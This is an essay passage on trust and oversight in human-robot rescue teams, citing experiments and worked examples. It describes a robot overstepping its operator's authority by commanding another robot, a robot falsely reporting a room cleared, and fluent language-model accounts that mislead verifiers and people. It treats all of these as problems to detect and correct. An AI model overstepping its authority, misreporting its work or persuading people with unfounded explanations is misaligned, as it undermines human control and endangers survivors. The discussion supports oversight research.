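The signs in the first step are ambiguous, because fewer overrides may mean that the commander trusts G1 or is too busy to look. A minimum level of trust protects a team only from undertrust. Suppose a task needs trust of 0.80, the commander trusts G1 at 0.85, and G1 succeeds 60% of the time. The work would go ahead when it shouldn't. A warning would help only if somebody knows how often G1 fails, so the loop depends on verifiers such as D.

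### How less autonomy reduces the trust required

A team that lacks the trust a task requires can also change the task. Variable autonomy means that a robot's independence can change during a mission, anywhere between remote control and working alone.

Suppose G1 has to move through a room where a survivor is lying. Success gains 1 and a mistake loses 19, so G1 should work alone only if the commander's trust in it exceeds 19/20, or 0.95. The commander's trust is only 0.85. If the commander watches through the camera and stops 90% of mistakes in time, the expected loss from a mistake falls to 1.9. Watching also takes up the commander's time, which reduces the gain from success to 0.5. The trust required is then 1.9/2.4, or 0.79, which is below 0.85, so the job can go ahead.

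But the team now relies on the commander's attention. If the commander must also watch G2 and stops only half of G1's mistakes, the loss is 9.5 and the trust required is 9.5/10, or 0.95 again. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) cites earlier models that weigh better decisions against the harm from poor coordination during transfers of control. In these models, one operator with several robots did better when the robots' autonomy could vary.

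### What the team experiments found

Webb and Hunt draw on the Bristol experiment, in which half of the participants lost contact with their two rovers for three minutes. Milivojevic and colleagues ran it in December 2023 with 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter. Most had never worked with a robot and had to rely on swift trust. In interviews, some said they had based this trust on how well made the rovers looked or on the university behind the study.

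| | No outage | Three-minute outage |
|---|---|---|
| Trust afterwards (0–100) | 81.1 | 60.5 |
| Messages to the two robots | 12.4 | 35.4 |
| Scans made alone | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Scans made with a robot | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Time taken | 6 min 15 s | 8 min 28 s |

All these differences were significant except the one in scans made with a robot. However, the fall in trust within the outage group, from 73.3 to 60.5, was not significant, and part of the gap between the groups arose because trust grew in the other group.

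People interpreted the message "Robot is unavailable" very differently. One participant thought the robots were being selfish and said, "I'm in charge." Others assumed that the robots had something more important to do. Another first suspected a signal fault and began to question the robots' integrity only after three or four failed calls. When contact returned, one participant was willing to go back only to "half trust".

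Giving a reason might have prevented some of this. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with 38 people playing a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined a call for help because it was evacuating someone the player couldn't see. Half of the players read only "I'm busy", while the others learned that the robot first had to help someone leave the building. Without the reason, trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 on a scale of 1 to 10 and recovered to 6.21 by the end of the game. With the reason, it fell from 7.95 to 4.74 and recovered to 7.89.

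The explanation did little to reduce the initial drop in trust, but it helped trust recover. A robot that measured the commander's trust right after explaining itself would wrongly conclude that the explanation had failed. The players could not check the reason they were given, so a false one might have worked just as well.

Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues (2024), in *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, looked for a way to detect trust without asking people about it. Using tracking data from 20 of the Bristol participants, they compared each person's speed with a robot's whenever the two were within two metres. Their measure, cross-approximate entropy, rises as the two patterns of movement become less alike. Among the ten people who had the outage, those whose movement diverged more from the blue robot's tended to lose more trust (correlation −0.65, p = 0.04). The correlation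 for the red robot, which most people used less, was not significant. In the group without an outage, neither robot's correlation was significant.

This is weak evidence. With ten people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.91 to −0.03. Even if movement and trust were unrelated, four independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time. Webb and colleagues add that people may have found it hard to regain their rhythm after three minutes without the robots. In a damaged building, rubble would also change everyone's speed. G1 shouldn't rely on synchrony alone, but it could treat a loss of synchrony as a reason to look for other signs of falling trust.

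In both Bristol studies, people lost trust in robots that did too little. In *Put Words into Action*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Kroon (2025) instead tested a robot that took too much initiative. Thirty people each led a simulated rescue with RescueBot, which searched on its own, and HelperBot, which followed orders. The team had agreed that the person controlled HelperBot. After about four minutes, RescueBot ordered HelperBot, without asking the person, to help it clear an obstacle or save a victim. The order served the mission but bypassed the person's authority.

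RescueBot then promised to do better. For half of the participants, it also began to recommend actions instead of announcing them, and a new button let these participants stop it from working with HelperBot. In the group that received only the promise, mean trust fell from 66.3 before the violation to 60.2 just after it and 58.8 at the end. In the group that received the promise and a less autonomous robot, it fell from 63.8 to 61.7 and then 55.1. The two repairs did not differ significantly, and neither restored trust.

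Reactions to the violation were mixed. Six of the 15 people who had the button never pressed it, and one participant thought the robots had followed every decision. The simulation also slowed severely as the mission went on, which could have lowered trust in both groups. Webb and Hunt mainly use variable autonomy to let a team work safely with less trust by giving a person more control. Kroon tested whether less autonomy repairs trust, so the result doesn't count against that use.

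### A constructed incident

The following incident and its numbers are invented. G1 reports room 12 clear, but in D's video, G1 appears to have left half the floor unscanned.

1. D estimates the probability that G1 broke the scan norm. From G1's record and its own error rates as a verifier, it gets 0.73.
2. D lowers its trust in G1. Its counts for G1 are 9 successes and 3 failures, a score of 0.75. Because D is unsure what happened, it adds 0.27 of a success and 0.73 of a failure. The score becomes 9.27/13, or 0.71.
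3. D asks G1 to scan the room again and gives its reasons. G1 was inside for two minutes, a full scan takes six, and the video shows no scan of the far half. G1 can agree or send evidence of its own.
4. If G1 hasn't settled the matter within a minute, D decides whether to tell the commander. It puts the harm from a false "clear" at 10 and the cost of an interruption at 4. The expected harm is 0.73 × 10, or 7.3, so D interrupts. It would do the same at any probability above 4/10, or 0.4.

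Suppose G1 answers with a wheel log that shows it covering the far half, and such a log is eight times as likely after a complete scan as after an incomplete one. The probability of a violation then falls to 0.25 and the expected harm to 2.5, so D doesn't interrupt. D's trust in G1 returns to 0.75. If G1 instead rescans the room and confirms that it had missed half, D records a full failure and the trust score falls to 9/13, or 0.69. This reduction is for the incomplete scan, and D doesn't lower the score further because G1 admitted it.

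The threshold is sensitive to the values used to calculate it. If the harm is 100 because a survivor may be inside, D should interrupt at a probability of 0.04. If the commander is guiding a firefighter down a burning stairwell and the harm of interrupting is 9, the original harm of 10 from staying silent gives a threshold of 0.9, and D should wait. The rule also assumes that a warning prevents the harm. If a busy commander dismisses half of D's warnings, each warning prevents only half as much harm on average, and the threshold doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. D would then not warn about room 12, just when the commander is most likely to have missed the problem. To avoid this without interrupting anyone, the tablet should mark the room as disputed as soon as D has doubts.

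Researchers have tested parts of this sequence separately. The first two steps roughly match an experiment by Grillo and colleagues in which humanoid robots judged one another's spoken reminders and adjusted their trust, though D sees only part of a room. For the third step, Karunatillake and colleagues simulated agents that argue about their duties, and Azhar and Sklar tested a robot that had to reach agreement with a person. Neither experiment had two robots dispute what one of them had just done. For the fourth step, *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* mentions virtual-reality tests of robots that choose when to ask an operator for help.

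The threshold based on expected harm and the whole sequence still need to be tested with rescue teams. Errors can build up from one step to the next. For example, if D overestimates its own accuracy, it will distrust G1 too much, argue too confidently and interrupt too often.

### A faulty robot that argues well

Suppose G1 runs on a language model and answers D with a fluent, detailed account of a complete scan. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes research in which longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), people tended to follow a family healthcare robot when it contradicted somebody's memory, and many did so even when they suspected a malfunction.

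D has some protection because it changes its estimate only when it gets new evidence, and G1's account is not evidence if G1 would have given the same account after skipping half the room. The greater danger is a record that the fault has corrupted. If a broken wheel sensor logs movement that never happened, the log will look the same after a complete scan and an incomplete one, so it shouldn't change D's estimate. But D doesn't know about the fault, so it lowers its estimate from 0.73 to 0.25 and stops pursuing the matter. D should therefore ask for evidence from a second instrument. If there is none, another scan is worth the few minutes it takes.

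If the dispute reaches the commander, the tablet can show D's video next to G1's log, with one line from each robot. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* also cites evidence that explanations help when they show where a person's reasoning differs from a model's. "Two minutes inside, six needed" gives the commander a specific discrepancy to look into, unlike a page of reassurance from G1.

### Several robots against a commander who is right

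A firefighter has heard tapping near room 12, so the commander believes someone is inside. G1, G2 and D all wrongly report that the room is empty. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied how people respond to several AI advisers. Their 348 participants made predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five AI models that were each right 70% of the time. Participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further improvement. Participants relied too heavily on advisers that agreed with one another, and a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform.

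The participants had recorded their own answers before they saw any advice. Having the commander decide first is therefore sensible, but it probably isn't enough protection.

*If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) cites some studies in which people conformed to a group of physical robots and others in which they did not. Persuasion may also affect people who are not its target. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites a study in which watching two robots reach agreement affected people's confidence in an opinion they had already stated.

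Whether the commander should defer to the robots depends on where their reports come from. Suppose the commander is right in 80% of such cases and each robot in 70%. If all three robots disagree with the commander and judge independently, the chance that the commander is right falls to 24%. If all three rely on the same faulty map, they count as one adviser and the chance is 63%. The tablet should therefore show how many separate observations support the robots' claim. The commander would learn much more from "One scan, repeated by three robots" than from three separate reports that the room is empty.

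Robots that run on language models may also persuade each other. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) reports that a language-model agent conformed far more when all six other agents agreed than when five did. This is another reason for each robot to commit to its verdict before it sees the others'. The tablet should show any dissent, but no robot should invent a doubt to make the commander feel freer to disagree.

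Even a commander who accepts the estimate of a 24% chance of a survivor should have the room searched again, because another scan takes only minutes. The robots can state their evidence once and then go back in.

### A commander who orders a violation

Late in the mission, G1 has scanned half of room 12 when the commander tells it to report the room cleared and move on. The commander has the authority to order G1 to leave and may have a good reason, such as a cracking ceiling, but the report would still be false. G1 should leave and say, "Moving on. I'm marking room 12 half scanned, because nobody has checked the far side." The commander may be annoyed and trust G1 less for a while, but if the results of the firefighting game apply here, giving the reason should help that trust recover.

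Under the approval norm, by contrast, the commander gives approval by knowingly ordering G1 into an occupied room. G1 should make sure the commander knows someone is inside, and can then comply.

The commander might also take over G1's controls or enter the false report by hand. G1 shouldn't lock the commander out, because people must be able to correct a robot that is wrong. G1 should keep its own record of what it scanned, so that anyone who relies on the report later can see that it conflicts with the record.

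D's usual rule of reporting violations to the commander doesn't help here, because the commander ordered this one. The concept of operations has to name someone else, such as the duty officer in the fire service's control room, and state which violations D should report to that person. Otherwise D would have to stay silent or decide for itself whose authority to bypass.

### Who should make the value judgements

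Hunt and colleagues would leave social values to people because the right choice depends on the circumstances, and a designer can't settle it in advance for every case. In their bomb example, the legal principle allows no loss of life, but social values might favour defusing the bomb even if someone dies, if that saves many others. Under its own values, the team might also consider whether it could continue its mission.

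Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, describe one way to divide decisions between a robot and its operator. The robot uses features such as the number of victims, how long the fire has burned and the risk of collapse to recognise morally sensitive situations. It passes decisions in those situations to the operator and makes the rest itself, but the operator can step in at any time. For example, the operator might have to decide whether to keep firefighters out of a building when that means leaving a victim inside. They argue that people must make such decisions because someone has to be accountable for them and a robot has no legal standing. They discussed with five experts how to measure human control in such a team, but did not test the approach with a working robot.

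But people under pressure may defer to the robot, which would make the human decision a formality. In the virtual fire, nearly three in five people followed a robot towards danger. A tired commander may approve a recommendation just as readily. Verhagen and colleagues require that the robot's explanations not bias the operator, but this is very hard to achieve because, even if every fact is true, the robot still chooses which facts to show and in what order.

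But people don't always defer to AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review which found that people more often relied on AI too little than too much, and research in which judges ignored helpful AI recommendations about bail. A commander who dismisses D's correct warnings is dangerous too, so urging people to be more sceptical of robots isn't enough.

Training can show whether a commander tends to intervene too rarely or too often. Verhagen and colleagues suggest measuring how often the operator steps in when the robot wrongly keeps a moral decision for itself. If the robot does this 20 times in an exercise and the commander steps in 12 times, the hit rate is 60%. Two of the five experts thought needless interventions mattered much less than missed ones. That is reasonable when testing control, but in a real search each needless intervention takes attention the commander may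 need for the next decision. All five experts thought that an operator who misses a decision because of overload lacks meaningful control. A second supervisor or fewer robots would help an overloaded commander more than another warning.

People can also make some value judgements before the mission, when nobody is in a hurry. D's threshold contains one, because whoever sets the harm at 10 and the interruption at 4 decides how much risk to a survivor justifies distracting the commander. The fire service should choose those numbers with its commanders, and D should not change them during the search.
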